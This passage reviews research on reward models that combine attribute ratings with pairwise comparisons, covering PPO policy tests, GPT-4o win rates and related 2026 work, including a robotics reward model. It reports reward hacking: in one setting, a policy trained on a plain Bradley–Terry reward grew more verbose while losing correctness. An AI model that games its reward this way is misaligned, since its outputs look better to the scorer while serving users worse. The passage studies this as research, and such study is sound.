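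When the reward models were built on Mistral 7B, neither plain Bradley–Terry nor GRM showed clear reward hacking in the unfamiliar setting, though the joint model still achieved higher gold rewards. All of these results use a policy with 2 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much joint training would protect a large policy from reward hacking.

GPT-4o then compared the PPO-trained policies' answers to 500 prompts. With HelpSteer2's ratings, the policy trained with the joint model won 75.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with plain Bradley–Terry and 69.5% against the one trained with GRM. With UltraFeedback's ratings, it won 71.3% and 65.7%. These leads are too large to be due to chance. However, GPT-4o's instructions listed level of detail among the criteria, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the length of the answers.

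The attribute scores of the PPO policies' answers in the unfamiliar setting suggest that length may matter. Training on the plain Bradley–Terry reward raised only complexity and verbosity and lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training on the joint model's reward raised all five. But the joint model's own attribute head produced these scores, and it shares a language model with the reward that the second policy was trained to maximise. Human grades for both sets of answers would be much stronger evidence.

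### Related results from 2026

Independent evidence on combining ratings and comparisons is indirect. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filtering experiments, adding correct mean ratings to the loss raised within-prompt accuracy on HelpSteer2 pairs but slightly lowered it on HelpSteer's groups of four, so information about absolute quality doesn't always improve ranking. They used one squared-error loss throughout, so they didn't test a model with two heads.

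Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, replace the usual head with a small network that starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a reward. Repeated runs give a distribution of rewards for one response. To train on comparisons, they add a Bradley–Terry loss to a regression-style loss. The regression-style loss uses fixed targets instead of ratings, with 0.5 for every chosen response and −0.5 for every rejected one. It therefore adds no information about absolute quality, since a pair of excellent answers gets the same targets as a pair of bad ones.

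Their other model, DRM-Multi-8B, does use both ratings and comparisons. Like ArmoRM, it adds a head trained on attribute ratings to a frozen Bradley–Terry reward model. In tests with the same data and language model, its diffusion head matched or outperformed ArmoRM and the quantile model QRM.

Comparisons alone may also be enough to recover something like a rating. Chen et al. (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, train a model to predict ordered quality levels and report accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. They conclude from the distribution of the model's scores that it captures absolute quality as well as relative rank.

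*Robometer* (2026) applies joint training to robotics. Its reward model evaluates videos of robots attempting a task, using a shared model with separate heads for progress, success and which of two attempts is better. The preference head processes both videos together, whereas a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately. Training with a Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered a measure of ranking quality from 0.655 to 0.325. At least for robot videos, the benefit of adding comparisons depends heavily on how the model learns from them.
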